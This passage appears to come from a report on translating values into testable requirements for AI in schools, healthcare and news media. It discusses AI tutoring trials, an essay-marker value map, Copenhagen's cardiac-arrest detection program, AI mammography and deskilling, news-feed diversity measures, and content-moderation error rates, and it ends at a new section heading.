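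The tester's count of first attempts matters because a log of whether students eventually got in would record Pocornie's case as a success, even though she needed a lamp. The count still omits the time a student loses and the state in which she then starts the exam. It also doesn't measure privacy, since a program that recognised every face would still monitor students in their bedrooms. That intrusion needs its own justification, starting with evidence that the program prevents cheating.

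Holding exams on campus would remove most of this conflict, but it would exclude students who can't travel. After the finding, the VU said it would reconsider whether and how to hold exams remotely, and named those students as one consideration.

### Personal help, learning and the teacher's judgement

An AI tutor can give every pupil individual help, which few schools could afford otherwise. But pupils may get answers from it without learning anything, and teachers may lose track of who understands what. Four in ten people aged 16 to 24 in the EU used generative AI for formal education in 2025, according to the European Commission's *New reports examine how AI and digital technologies are shaping education* (2026). The Commission warns that better performance with AI does not necessarily mean better learning.

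An experiment by Contractor and Reyes (2026), *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, shows the difference clearly. They gave 211 American undergraduates up to 35 minutes to study an unfamiliar topic, such as gene editing, and write an essay about it. Half of the sessions, chosen at random, allowed AI, and about 70% of the students in them used it. All the students then took a test without AI and returned a week later for another test and essay, also without AI.

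Students with access to AI scored 7.2 percentage points higher on the first test and 3.9 points higher a week later. The later gain equals 0.21 standard deviations (SD, a measure of how spread out scores are), enough to move an average student to about the 58th percentile. Across 14 other studies, the average effect was 0.19 SD. AI access helped on the whole, even with an ordinary chatbot not designed for teaching.

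How students used the chatbot seems to matter a great deal. Those who had it do the work for them handed in essays 1.50 SD better than those of the control group, which had no AI. A week later, writing unaided, they did 0.14 SD worse than the control group. Students who mainly asked for explanations wrote first essays hardly better than the control group's, but they kept most of their lead on the tests. A teacher who judged the chatbot by the first essays would therefore think it had most helped the students who had it do the work, although they learned least.

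These last comparisons are weak on their own, because only 9% of the AI users, about seven people, delegated everything, and they chose to do so. Experiments that randomly assign how people use AI give better evidence. Contractor and Reyes found six, and in four of them steering learners towards working with the AI raised later test scores, by between 0.13 and 0.78 standard deviations. In one of the four, Bastani and colleagues compared an ordinary GPT-4 chat with a version that gave teacher-designed hints in Turkish high-school maths classes. Pupils with the ordinary chat did better than pupils without AI while practising but scored 17% lower in the exam that followed. The version with hints largely avoided this loss.

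*AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (LearnLM Team, 2025) reports a trial that kept a human in charge. An AI model drafted each message in a maths chat with pupils, and an expert tutor revised it until they would have been happy to send it themselves. The trial involved 165 pupils at five British secondary schools. The tutors approved 76.4% of the drafts with at most a character or two changed. Pupils who received these messages did at least as well as those who chatted with human tutors alone, and solved 66.2% of new problems on the next topics, compared with 60.7%. These results are encouraging, but they come from a system in which an expert checked every message, which is much more expensive than an AI model alone. Google and the maths platform Eedi also ran the trial on their own product, so it falls short of the Council of Europe's standard of independent evidence.

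The approval figure is limited evidence of the tutors' judgement. Tutors might approve three-quarters of the drafts because the drafts are good, or because the tutors have stopped reading carefully. A school could check by including some drafts with deliberate mistakes and counting how many the tutors catch.

For learning, the requirement could be that pupils who have used the tutor do at least as well without it as pupils who have revised in the usual way. A randomised trial would measure this with a delayed test taken without AI. Pupils' own estimates of the benefit are a poor substitute. In Contractor and Reyes's experiment, students who had not been allowed AI thought it would have raised their scores by 25.5 points, more than six times the real effect.

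A test after a week can't detect slower changes, such as pupils giving up sooner on hard problems after two years of working with a patient AI. An average can also hide a few pupils who delegate all their work to the AI and fall behind. And the product may change before anyone publishes the results. Contractor and Reyes's students used GPT-4o, which is far behind the models of December 2026. *Evaluating AI Tutoring at the Speed of Innovation* (2026) therefore recommends quick randomised trials led by practitioners, and uses one to evaluate Medly, an AI tutor for GCSE science, independently of its maker. Schools could repeat such a trial after each major update.

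### A value map for an essay marker

The school with the AI essay marker, where 60 of the 400 pupils write in a second language, can learn from what went wrong in these cases. The AI gives each essay a mark out of 20, and a teacher signs it off. The pass marks in this map are invented.

| Value | Norm | Requirement and test | What the test would miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Justice to the individual | A mark depends only on the pupil's own essay | Submit 200 essays again under other schools' names and in different batches. No more than two marks change by over one point | Clues to a pupil's background inside the essay itself |
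| Comparability | A 14 means the same in every school | On 1,000 essays, the marker agrees with an examiner at least as often as two examiners agree with each other | Mistakes that examiners share, such as undervaluing an unusual argument |
| Equality | Equally good essays get equal marks, whatever the pupil's first language | Compared with examiners' marks, the marker undermarks second-language pupils by less than half a mark on average | Bias that examiners share, and harm to small groups, such as speakers of one language |
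| Learning | Marking rewards better writing | Pad 100 essays with long words and stock phrases. None gains a mark. Pupils' handwritten essays a year later are no worse than in similar schools without the marker | Pupils who stop taking risks because a safe essay scores well |
| The teacher's judgement | A teacher really decides | Change 20 proposed marks by four points without telling the teachers. They correct at least 18 | Whether teachers are as careful at the end of a long day |
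| Privacy | The provider uses essays only for marking | Submit 50 invented essays, then search the provider's systems after the appeal deadline. Nothing remains | Anything a model has already learned from the essays |
| Redress | Pupils can contest a mark | A teacher who hasn't seen the first mark re-marks the essay within ten days. Check the dates of all appeals | Pupils who didn't dare to appeal |

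Consistent with the argument for minimum requirements, good results in one row should not make up for a failure in another. England's model would have failed the first test. The last row sets a ten-day limit for what took seven months in Pocornie's case.

The school can't run all of these tests itself. Suppose the differences between the marker's marks and the examiners' have a standard deviation of two marks. If the school compared its 60 second-language pupils with the other 340, the margin of error for the gap would be about 1.96 × 2 × √(1/60 + 1/340) = 0.55 marks, so it could not reliably tell a gap of half a mark from no gap. With 500 essays from each group, the margin falls to about 0.25, and the marker passes if the measured gap is below 0.25. Only the provider, or several schools together, can collect that many essays. But the provider cannot check whether this school's teachers read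 the essays before they sign.

The map is weakest where it relies on examiners, because the tests for comparability and equality both treat their marks as correct. If examiners also penalise phrasing that is unusual but correct, the AI marker can copy their bias and still pass both tests. One remedy is to have an editor rewrite 100 essays by second-language pupils in more conventional phrasing, without changing the argument or correcting any real errors. The marker should then give both versions the same mark. This check doesn't need examiners, but it depends on the editor's skill.

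The equality and privacy requirements conflict. To test for equality, the provider needs essays labelled with the writers' first language and must keep them to test later versions, but the privacy requirement is to delete everything. The provider can remove most of this conflict by keeping a separate collection of essays from volunteers who agreed to this use and deleting all the others.

The conflict between comparability and the teacher's judgement is harder to remove. If teachers can change any mark, marks at generous schools will drift upwards, as they did in England in 2020, but a teacher's signature is worthless without the power to change marks. The school could let teachers change a mark if they write down a reason based on the essay, and have a teacher from another school re-mark a sample of the essays whose marks were changed, without seeing either mark. Some drift would continue,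 and whoever accepts it should record that decision, along with the rejected option of making the marker's decision final.

The figure of half a mark is also a choice, and it matters most to pupils near the pass mark. As with the minimum for triage software, a public authority should set it after hearing from teachers and second-language pupils. If the provider replaces the language model in April, the school needs new results before using the marker in June.

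## Value conflicts in healthcare

Hospitals and emergency services sometimes test AI systems in randomised trials, as they do with drugs. Copenhagen's emergency medical service ran such a trial on a program that listens to emergency calls. A group of ethicists, doctors, lawyers and engineers also examined the program for conflicts between values.

### A program that listens for cardiac arrest

When someone's heart stops, every minute without resuscitation lowers their chance of survival by about 10%. A bystander can keep the blood flowing by pressing on the patient's chest, but the dispatcher who answers the emergency call first has to recognise the cardiac arrest. Copenhagen's dispatchers, who are medically trained, missed about a quarter of cardiac arrests outside hospital. Only about 1% of calls are about a cardiac arrest, so each dispatcher hears 10 to 20 a year. Some callers also mistake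 a dying patient's gasps for normal breathing.

The program turns the conversation into text and looks for signs of cardiac arrest. If the caller says the patient is unconscious and has blue lips, for example, an alert appears on the dispatcher's screen, and the dispatcher decides what to do. An earlier version also used background sounds, but the developers stopped using these sounds because passing buses and scraping chairs resembled gasping and caused too many false alarms.

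The test used recordings of 108,607 calls from 2014, including 918 about a cardiac arrest that the researchers could analyse. The program found more of these arrests than the dispatchers had, and it typically took 44 seconds instead of 54. But only 21% of its alerts were correct, compared with 33% of the dispatchers' alerts.

The randomised trial began in September 2018 and ended in January 2020. The program flagged 5,242 calls, and chance determined whether the dispatcher saw the alert. Blomberg and colleagues published the results in *JAMA Network Open* in 2021:

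| | Alert hidden | Alert shown |
|---|---|---|
| Calls flagged by the program | 2,661 | 2,581 |
| Confirmed cardiac arrests | 336 | 318 |
| Arrests the dispatcher recognised | 304 (90.5%) | 296 (93.1%) |

The difference is 2.6 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 4 points, so the alerts might help by almost 7 points or do slight harm. There was little room for improvement, because dispatchers who saw no alert recognised nine in ten of the arrests that the program flagged.

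The trial did not measure survival, which would have required several cities or about eight years. The service began using the program regularly in autumn 2020, before the results were public.

### How Z-Inspection works

In *On Assessing Trustworthy AI in Healthcare*, Zicari, Brusseau and colleagues (2021) assessed the program with the Z-Inspection method, which builds on the seven requirements in the EU expert group's 2019 guidelines. They criticise the guidelines for offering a static checklist that isn't adapted to any sector. The method has three phases: set up, assess and resolve.

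In the set-up phase, the organisers check for conflicts of interest, assemble a mixed team and decide what the assessment will cover. About 30 people took part in the Copenhagen assessment, including philosophers, cardiologists, legal researchers, social scientists, AI engineers and patient representatives. They looked at the software, the call centre and the health service around it. They left out the start-up that built the program because of its commercial interest, and did not sign a confidentiality agreement with it. As a result, they never saw how the model works inside.

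In the first of the assess phase's four tasks, the team writes socio-technical scenarios, which describe who uses the system or is affected by it, what each of them wants, and how they interact. In the Copenhagen scenario, the caller wants clear instructions, the dispatcher wants correct information, and the start-up wants profit and a good reputation. If the patient dies, the family may want to know who was responsible. Following a call from each person's point of view helps the team notice problems, such as a dispatcher having to justify ignoring an alert that nobody can explain.

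While working on the scenarios, the team also collects evidence about claims made for the system. The main claim in Copenhagen was that the program would detect cardiac arrest faster and more reliably than people do. The team compared the study of old recordings with the trial and reproduced the trial's findings from an anonymised dataset. The dataset contained no audio, so the team could check the statistics but not the model.

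The second task is to list issues in the experts' own words. In the third, they map each issue to one of the guidelines' four ethical principles, then to one of the seven requirements and a subheading. Four working groups did this separately in Copenhagen, so that no single view would dominate, and merged their results in a workshop. The merged list has ten issues, including these:

| Issue | Requirement |
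|---|---|
| Nobody has settled whether the program advises dispatchers or controls them | Human agency and oversight |
| The program raises more false alarms than dispatchers do | Technical robustness and safety |
| It is unclear who can see callers' personal data | Privacy and data governance |
| Dispatchers can't tell why an alert appeared | Transparency |
| The training data may include too few accents and languages | Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness |
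| The program's added value is unclear | Societal and environmental well-being |

The last row is a poor fit. The seven requirements have no heading for whether a medical tool helps patients, arguably the most important question about it, so the team filed this question under effects on society and democracy. The team placed none of the ten issues under accountability, even though it had discussed at length who would be liable if a dispatcher ignored a correct alert. Mapping makes a long discussion manageable, but a reader who saw only the table would miss the concern about liability.

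The fourth task is to verify the claims and revise the list. Zicari and colleagues left this to a later paper, so their ten issues still need checking. In the resolve phase, the team makes recommendations and, if necessary, arranges for someone to monitor the system over time.

### Tensions, recommendations and limits

The team also identified nine tensions between values, using a published catalogue of common ones, and sorted them by how hard they are to avoid. A true dilemma would arise for any AI system addressing the same problem, while a dilemma in practice comes from this system's particular features. A false dilemma would be removed by a well-known technical procedure.

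| Tension | In Copenhagen |
|---|---|
| Autonomy and accuracy | The program might do better or worse without a human dispatcher |
| Privacy and accuracy | More data would probably improve the program but is harder to protect |
| Autonomy and quality of service | Researchers obtained consent from dispatchers but not from callers or patients |
| Fairness and accuracy | The program may be accurate on average but fail some minorities |
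| Safety and efficiency | False alarms can lead to unnecessary treatment |
| Accuracy and explainability | A program that people can understand might be less accurate |
| Security and accessibility | Openness about the program could help attackers |
| Utility and economic interests | The program should help patients without disrupting the service |
| Safety and convenience | Clinical trials improve safety but take time and money |

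The team classed all of these tensions as true dilemmas except the one about consent. But the tension between fairness and accuracy could be a false dilemma by the team's own definitions. The team recommends training the program on calls that represent the population better, which would probably make it both fairer and more accurate.

There were five preliminary recommendations:

1. Help dispatchers to understand the alerts, for example by showing which words contributed most.
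2. Use more representative training data, or warn dispatchers when a call is unlike the calls the program learned from.
3. Involve potential callers and patients in redesigning the system.
4. Study how the dispatcher's questions affect the program's accuracy.
5. Ask the authorities whether the program needs certification as a medical device, which it did not have.

Zicari and colleagues acknowledge several limits of their inspection process. The team can't make an organisation follow its advice, although organisations that volunteer for an inspection tend to be open to change. Fitting issues into set categories loses ethical nuance, and the experts found it surprisingly difficult. The inspection doesn't replace a legal review. The team also had no information about how much energy training the model used. An inaccurate inspection could harm the organisation that asked for it.

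One further reason for caution is that Blomberg, who led the work on the program, is also one of the paper's authors. The paper describes the assessment as a self-assessment by independent experts together with him. His knowledge was clearly useful, but an outside reader may want a second opinion. Another reason is that four groups worked separately, but the paper gives only the merged list of issues. Publishing each group's list would have given some idea of how much another team's results might differ.

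### Benefit, explanation and the dispatcher's judgement

The hardest question in the Copenhagen case is whether dispatchers should be free to ignore the program's alerts. Zicari and colleagues point out that the program detects a larger share of cardiac arrests than dispatchers do, so some patients will die if dispatchers may overrule it. For the patient, it makes no difference whether a person or a machine made the mistake. But a dispatcher who must obey the program might still be blamed for a decision they didn't make.

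At the level of accuracy seen in the trial, requiring dispatchers to obey the alerts would be hard to defend. In the group without visible alerts, dispatchers missed 32 of the 336 patients. If they had been obliged to treat every flagged call as a cardiac arrest, they would have found those 32 but also treated 2,325 other calls as cardiac arrests, or about 73 for each extra patient. The rule would have added somewhat fewer false alarms than that, since dispatchers already suspected an arrest in some of those calls. But each false alarm can send an ambulance to the wrong person, and chest compressions can break ribs.

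Dispatchers in the trial who saw an alert had instructions to ask again whether the patient was conscious and breathing. This was a good compromise because the decision stays with the dispatcher and a false alarm usually adds only a few seconds to the call. The emergency service could require dispatchers to repeat both questions within 15 seconds of an alert, and check 100 recordings to see whether they do. However, this test can't show whether the dispatcher drew the right conclusion from the answers.

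Whether explanations would help is less clear. The first recommendation is based on the idea that dispatchers ignored alerts because they didn't trust a program they couldn't understand, but elsewhere in the paper this is only one hypothesis. Dispatchers might also have grown tired of false alarms, since fewer than one alert in five was right, or the alert might have been too easy to overlook. An explanation could even distract a dispatcher who is trying to calm a caller. The service could test this by highlighting the most important words in randomly chosen alerts, then comparing how many arrests dispatchers recognise, and how quickly, with and without the highlighting.

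If the highlighted words made no difference, explanations could still be useful after the call. A supervisor might need one to correct a recurring fault, and a family might need one to make a complaint. The program could show a plain alert during the call and store an explanation for later, which would remove part of the conflict.

### Using sensitive data to find discrimination

In one workshop, the team heard that the program missed more cardiac arrests when callers did not speak Danish or had a heavy dialect. The developers had trained it only on Danish, while some dispatchers also speak English or German. The test data did not include ethnic origin, so the team could only suspect that the program worked less well for ethnic minorities. Leaving out ethnic origin protects callers' privacy but makes discrimination harder to detect.

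The GDPR generally bans the use of "special categories" of personal data, such as data about ethnicity, health, religion, political opinions and sexual orientation. The original AI Act created an exception for providers of high-risk systems who need such data to find and correct bias. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) extends this exception to deployers of high-risk systems, and to providers and deployers of other AI systems and models. According to its preamble, deployers can also cause bias, and bias can arise in systems that are not high-risk.

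The rule is now in Article 4a of the AI Act. According to the text on artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 4a* page, using the data must be strictly necessary, and six conditions apply:

1. Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not do the job.
2. The organisation limits reuse of the data and protects it with up-to-date security, such as replacing names with codes.
3. Only authorised people have access, and the organisation documents that access.
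4. No other party receives or sees the data.
5. The organisation deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the storage period ends, whichever comes first.
6. Its records explain why it needed sensitive data and why other data would not have been enough.

For the newly covered organisations, the suspected bias must also be likely to affect people's health or safety, harm their fundamental rights or lead to unlawful discrimination. Article 4a allows these organisations to test for bias but does not require it. Providers of high-risk systems will have a duty to look for bias, but for medical devices that duty only starts in August 2028. Providers can already use the data to prepare.

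In January 2026 the EU's data protection bodies asked that this exception apply only where strictly necessary and stay clearly limited, the National Law Review reports. The CSNPH, a Belgian advisory council on disability, wants bias tests to be mandatory for medical AI, according to The Brussels Times' *Using AI in healthcare exposes patients to risks, report warns*. The two positions are compatible because a law could require a bias test and still restrict the data it uses.

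Under the first condition, the Copenhagen service should start by comparing callers who speak fluent Danish with those who don't, because language is not a special category of data. It would still need a legal basis for using the calls, which contain health data. If the gap disappeared once the developers added recordings of people with different accents, the service would have little reason to collect data on ethnic origin. It would have a much stronger case for collecting that data if fluent speakers from one minority still did worse.

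The fourth condition makes small groups hard to study. Copenhagen has about 1,000 cardiac arrests a year. Suppose 50 of them involve callers from one minority, and the program flags 85% of them. The margin of error is about 10 percentage points, so even a serious gap could go unnoticed. Combining results from ten services with similar numbers would reduce the margin to about 3 points, but the services couldn't pool their callers' records if no other party may see those records. Each service could instead count its own flagged and missed arrests and share only the totals. This should satisfy both values, as long as the groups are large enough that nobody can identify a caller from the totals.

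Deletion also makes a test harder to repeat, as it did for the essay marker. The service should at least keep the totals, the test method and the program's version number. It would have to collect new data after a major update, which costs more but avoids keeping a permanent list of callers' ethnic origins.

### Efficiency and clinical skill

In a much larger test of AI, Swedish researchers randomly assigned about 106,000 women to one of two breast cancer screening procedures. In the standard procedure, two radiologists read each mammogram. In the other, an AI system gave each mammogram a risk score and marked suspicious areas. One radiologist then read most of the mammograms, and two read those with the highest scores. Gommers and colleagues published the results in *The Lancet* in January 2026.

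In one trial, radiologists using AI detected 80.5% of cancers at screening, compared with 73.8% for the standard procedure, and raised no more false alarms. Cancers that appeared between screenings were 12% less common in the AI group, though this difference could be due to chance. In earlier results from the same trial, AI reduced the number of readings by 44%.

This is strong evidence that the system benefits patients, and far better than the evidence for most medical AI. Some uncertainty remains even about the benefit, because a higher detection rate doesn't by itself mean fewer women die. Screening can find slow-growing cancers that would never have caused harm. A fall in cancers diagnosed between screenings would be better evidence, but the trial could not establish one.

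The main results provide little evidence about other values. They are averages, so they can't rule out that the system works less well for some groups of women. They also don't measure whether women knew that AI had helped to read their mammogram, whether anyone could explain a missed cancer to them, or what happened to their images afterwards. A health authority needs separate evidence to check these points.

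The trial also left clinical skill, another value, untested. The radiologists in the AI group had help, so their results do not show how well they would read mammograms without AI after several years of using it. Zicari and colleagues raised the same worry about dispatchers, who might pay less attention and begin to find it easier to accept an alert than to reject one.

The best-known evidence of deskilling comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help find adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Among examinations done without AI, the share in which doctors found at least one adenoma fell from 28.4% in the three months before the AI was introduced to 22.4% in the three months after.

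The fall is large enough to take seriously, but the study was not randomised. Doctors examined different patients in the two periods and may have used AI for the patients they were most concerned about. A heavier workload could also have made them less thorough. The study doesn't establish how long the effect lasts or whether it occurs in mammography.

Radiologists need to be able to read scans unaided, even if they normally work with AI. They need this skill when the system breaks down, and also to check its results, because a radiologist who can't spot a cancer without help is unlikely to notice when the AI has missed one. Human oversight of the kind the AI Act requires therefore depends partly on a skill that using AI may weaken.

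A hospital could require its radiologists to remain as good at reading mammograms without AI as they were before they started using it. To check this, each radiologist would read 200 old mammograms once a year, 60 of them showing cancer. For one radiologist who finds about 74% of cancers, the margin of error is roughly 11 points, which is too wide to detect a loss like the one in Poland. For a group of 20, the margin on the change between two tests is about 3.5 points, so the hospital could detect a group-wide fall of 6 points. These figures are rough because they treat the readings as independent, even though everyone reads the same images.

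The test would miss some of the problem, because radiologists know they are being tested and will probably concentrate harder than usual. It also would not measure the effect on new radiologists, who may never learn to read mammograms without AI. If the group's results fell, the hospital could set aside some mammograms each week for radiologists to read without AI. This would give them practice but lose part of the 44% saving.

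### What two expert groups ask assessors to check

*FUTURE-AI* (Lekadir, Feragen and colleagues, 2023) is a guideline for AI in healthcare that 117 experts from 50 countries agreed on over two years, with seven rounds of feedback. Its 30 best practices, grouped under six principles, cover an AI tool from design to monitoring after its introduction. The table applies the principles to Copenhagen. Its questions are illustrative, and the answers come from the 2021 assessment.

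| Principle | Question about the Copenhagen program | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Fairness | Does it detect cardiac arrest equally well for all callers? | Apparently not for people who speak no Danish or have a heavy dialect |
| Universality | Does it work in other places? | Unknown, since both studies used Copenhagen calls |
| Traceability | Can an outsider trace how the developers built it? | Only in part, because the details belong to the company |
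| Usability | Do dispatchers do better with it? | The trial found no significant improvement |
| Robustness | Does it cope with difficult calls? | It missed more arrests when the caller was not beside the patient |
| Explainability | Can a dispatcher tell why an alert appeared? | No |

On 30 September 2026, Europe's science academies (EASAC) and medical academies (FEAM) jointly published *AI in European Healthcare*. Its ten recommendations are for policymakers, but several can easily be turned into checks. The first is to make evaluation of a system's net benefit mandatory, both before and after its introduction. According to EASAC, this evaluation should include clinical outcomes, patient safety, security, equity, quality of life and cost-effectiveness. The Copenhagen program would have failed the check on clinical outcomes in 2020, because nobody had measured whether more patients survived.

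The academies also want health services to tell patients when AI is used, give them an accessible way to complain, and have independent bodies monitor and audit the systems. In Copenhagen, callers did not know that a program was listening. An assessor could ask for the notice given to patients, the number of complaints and the service's response times.

Luis Martí-Bonmatí, who co-chaired the report, warned that models trained on limited data can give results biased by sex, age or country unless developers validate them in other populations (Europa Press' *Expertos europeos reclaman una "supervisión humana estricta" para la IA sanitaria* (2026)). For the mammography system, this would mean repeating the comparison outside Sweden. According to the European Science-Media Hub's *Can we balance AI innovation in healthcare with data privacy* (2026), companies can validate their products on a shared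 European collection of cancer images, which has more than 60 million images so far and could make part of this easier. Tests on stored images can measure how well the software finds cancers, but not how local radiologists would work with it.

Martí-Bonmatí also told Europa Press that everyone in the group supported strict human oversight of high-risk medical AI, but that balancing regulation against innovation was perhaps the most controversial point. He also co-wrote FUTURE-AI, so the two documents are not entirely independent, and their agreement supports each of them less than it might appear to.

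## Value conflicts in media

Schools and hospitals will have to follow the AI Act's high-risk rules, so anyone translating values into requirements for an exam-marking or triage system knows which duties to start from. Most AI in the media is not high-risk, so an assessor of a news feed has to gather requirements from several laws and from newsrooms' own codes. None of these settles the most important question of what people ought to see. This is partly deliberate, given that the EU Charter protects media freedom.

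### Where the requirements come from

| Source | What it demands | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Digital Services Act (DSA) | Online platforms explain how they rank content, give reasons when they remove a post, and don't leave complaints entirely to machines. Platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU also offer a feed without profiling, reduce risks to rights, public debate and elections, and undergo yearly audits | How many wrongful removals are acceptable |
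| European Media Freedom Act, mostly in force since August 2025 | States don't interfere in editorial decisions. Before a very large platform suspends a news outlet's content for breaking its terms, it normally gives reasons and 24 hours to reply | Whether the platform takes the reply seriously |
| AI Act, Article 50, in force since August 2026 | Providers mark synthetic content in a machine-readable way. Deployers disclose deepfakes and AI-generated text on matters of public interest | How carefully an editor must check AI-written text |
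| Newsroom codes | Whatever the newsroom promises | Nearly everything else |

The DSA covers social networks and video sites, but it generally doesn't cover how a newspaper ranks stories on its own website. Often, only codes address that ranking. The best-known is the Paris Charter on AI and Journalism, which the press freedom group Reporters Without Borders (RSF) initiated in 2023. One of its ten principles is that recommendation systems should uphold the diversity of information, but the charter doesn't define what makes a feed diverse.

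According to the law firm Cobalt, Article 50 of the AI Act requires deployers to disclose AI-generated text on matters of public interest unless a person has reviewed the text and someone takes editorial responsibility for it. A newspaper can therefore publish an AI-written report on the city budget without a label once an editor has approved it. This makes sense if the editor really checks the report, but readers may still want to know that AI wrote it. *AI information gateway use grows, but audiences still reject AI-made news* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) reports that only 12% of people in a nine-country survey were comfortable with news made entirely by AI. An assessor could test the editors' review by planting mistakes in 20 drafts and counting how many they catch.

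### Relevance and diversity in a news feed

A news feed can be relevant to a reader without being diverse. If a regional newspaper uses a program to fill each reader's home page, and the program ranks stories by how likely the reader is to click, a football fan will get football and may never learn that the council wants to close the local hospital.

It is harder to say what a diverse feed would be. Computer scientists usually measure how much the items in a list differ from one another. By that standard, four stories about football, cooking, cars and the weather are very diverse, though they are not much help to a voter. Vrijenhoek, Möller and colleagues (2020), in *Recommenders with a mission*, start instead from four theories of democracy, following the media law scholar Natali Helberger. They propose five measures:

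- Calibration compares the topics or difficulty of the recommended articles with what the reader has read before.
- Fragmentation compares the news events recommended to different readers.
- Activation compares how emotional the recommended articles are with the articles available.
- Representation compares the political viewpoints in the two.
- Alternative Voices compares how much space people from minority groups get in the two.

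A high score means a large difference, which may be good or bad depending on the theory:

| Theory | What citizens need from the news | Scores it asks for |
|---|---|---|
| Liberal | Stories that suit their own interests, even if those are celebrities and cats | Low Calibration; high Fragmentation |
| Participatory | Shared knowledge of important topics, at a level each reader can follow | High Calibration for topics but low for difficulty; low Fragmentation; medium Activation and Alternative Voices; viewpoints in proportion to their frequency |
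| Deliberative | Competing views, presented equally and calmly | Low Fragmentation and Activation; equal space for each viewpoint |
| Critical | Voices that usually go unheard, including angry ones | High Activation and Alternative Voices; most space for the rarest viewpoints |

The original measures used different scales and mostly ignored the order of the articles. Vrijenhoek, Bénédict and colleagues (2022), in *RADio*, put all five on a scale from 0 to 1 and gave more weight to articles near the top, since readers often don't scroll down. An article in position i has a weight of 1/i. The share of a viewpoint x in the feed is then

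Q(x) = (total weight of the articles with viewpoint x) / (total weight of all the articles)

P is the distribution to compare the feed with, such as the viewpoints in all available articles, and M is the average of P and Q. The difference between feed and comparison is

D = √(H(M) − ½H(P) − ½H(Q)), where H(P) = −Σ P(x) log₂ P(x)

H is the entropy, which measures how evenly a distribution is spread. D is 0 if the two distributions are identical and 1 if they have nothing in common.

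For example, suppose 75% of the newspaper's articles about the hospital support closing it and 25% oppose closing it. A reader's feed has four of these articles, three in favour and one against. The weights 1, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/4 give the four positions in the feed 48%, 24%, 16% and 12% of the total. The opposing viewpoint therefore has a 24% share if its article comes second and a 48% share if it comes first.

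| Feed | Difference from 75/25 (participatory) | Difference from 50/50 (deliberative) | Difference from 25/75 (critical) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opposing article second | 0.01 | 0.23 | 0.44 |
| Opposing article first | 0.20 | 0.02 | 0.24 |

Both feeds contain the same four articles, but a participatory editor should prefer the first feed and a deliberative editor should prefer the second. A critical editor would also prefer the second but would want more opposing articles. The liberal theory has no requirement about viewpoints, so a liberal editor would only ask which order suits the reader. A report that the feed "scored 0.20 for representation" is therefore meaningless unless it also names the theory used.

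Vrijenhoek and colleagues tried the measures on data from MSN News. Four of their six recommenders were neural networks trained to predict clicks, one chose the most popular articles and one chose at random. The neural networks scored about 0.41 for relevance, which is higher when the articles people clicked are nearer the top, and random choice scored 0.29. But random choice had about twice the neural networks' score for Representation (0.26 against 0.12 to 0.14) and the highest score on every other measure of difference too.

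Vrijenhoek and colleagues don't accept that random choice is the best option under the critical theory, although the theory's preference for high Alternative Voices scores seems to favour it. Another reason for doubt is that the score doesn't show whether a feed over-represents or under-represents minority voices. If they have 10% of the available coverage, a feed scores 0.23 whether it leaves them out completely or gives them 32%. An assessor therefore needs to see the shares as well as the score.

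The test also counted people in the news as minority voices if a program couldn't match them to a Wikipedia page, so a village mayor without a page would count but a famous Roma politician with one would not. Vrijenhoek and colleagues admit that this is a great oversimplification. A more accurate test would need data about people's backgrounds, and measuring whether minority readers get a diverse feed would need data about what they read. *How public datasets constrain the development of diversity-aware news recommender systems* (2025) accepts that privacy may outweigh diversity in such cases.

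Another weakness is that the feed is usually compared with the newspaper's own articles. If 75% of those articles favour closing the hospital because the owner does, a perfectly proportional feed repeats the owner's slant. *RADio* (Vrijenhoek, Bénédict and colleagues, 2024), the extended version of the framework, suggests comparing the feed with other outlets' coverage or with official statistics, such as each party's share of seats in government.

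The framework leaves the choice of theory to the media organisation and recommends that editors, engineers and managers make it together. They can choose more than one. Vrijenhoek and colleagues imagine a newspaper website with a small section called "A different perspective" that follows the critical theory. The rest of the page could follow liberal principles, which would reduce the conflict between relevance and diversity, as long as people read the section.

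### Free expression and protection from harm

Platforms use automated moderation to find threats, hate speech and other harmful posts among far more material than people could check. As with triage software, a stricter setting misses less harm but raises more false alarms, so platforms remove more posts that break no rule.

YouTube made this trade-off openly in spring 2020, when COVID-19 kept many of its human reviewers at home. It relied more on automated removal and decided that it would rather remove too much than too little. Its transparency reports contain the results:

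| | January to March 2020 | April to June 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Videos removed | 6.1 million | 11.4 million |
| Appeals | about 166,000 | about 325,000 |
| Videos restored after an appeal | about 41,000 | about 160,000 |
| Share of appeals that succeeded | 25% | 49% |

At least 160,000 of the 11.4 million removals in the second period, or 1.4%, were therefore wrong. The true share could be much higher because fewer than 3% of removals led to an appeal. But we can't conclude that half of all removals were wrong, since people with a good case are probably more likely to appeal.

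In January 2025, Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, estimated that one or two in every ten of its removals the month before may have been mistakes. It had been removing millions of items a day. It then decided to limit automated removal mainly to illegal content and serious violations, and to wait for users to report the rest. This gave more weight to expression than to protection, the opposite of YouTube's earlier choice. Neither company had consulted the people who would be silenced or abused as a result.

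The DSA requires platforms to publish indicators of the accuracy of their automated moderation and its possible rate of error. These figures need careful reading. Suppose a platform has a million posts, of which 10,000 break its rules (the figures are invented). Its program removes 90% of the harmful posts and wrongly removes 1% of the others:

- It correctly removes 9,000 posts and misses 1,000.
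- It wrongly removes 1% of 990,000 posts, or 9,900.
- It makes the right decision about 989,100 posts, so its accuracy is 98.9%.
- But 9,900 of its 18,900 removals are wrong, or 52%.

The company could truthfully report an error rate of 1.1%, even though most of the people whose posts it removed had done nothing wrong.

A better requirement would set separate limits for wrongful removals and missed harm. To test it, reviewers who speak the language would judge random samples of removed and remaining posts without knowing what the program had decided. The limit on wrongful removals is much easier to check. In the example, a sample of 2,000 removed posts would contain about 1,050 mistakes, but a sample of 2,000 remaining posts would contain only about two harmful ones. The platform would therefore need a far larger sample of remaining posts to measure missed harm as reliably as it measures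 wrongful removals.

Very large platforms must also break down their accuracy figures by the official languages of the member states. This breakdown would show whether a program handles German well and Latvian badly, but not whether it regularly mistakes harmless Arabic posts for threats, because Arabic is not one of those languages.

### Access and accuracy when AI assistants answer questions about the news

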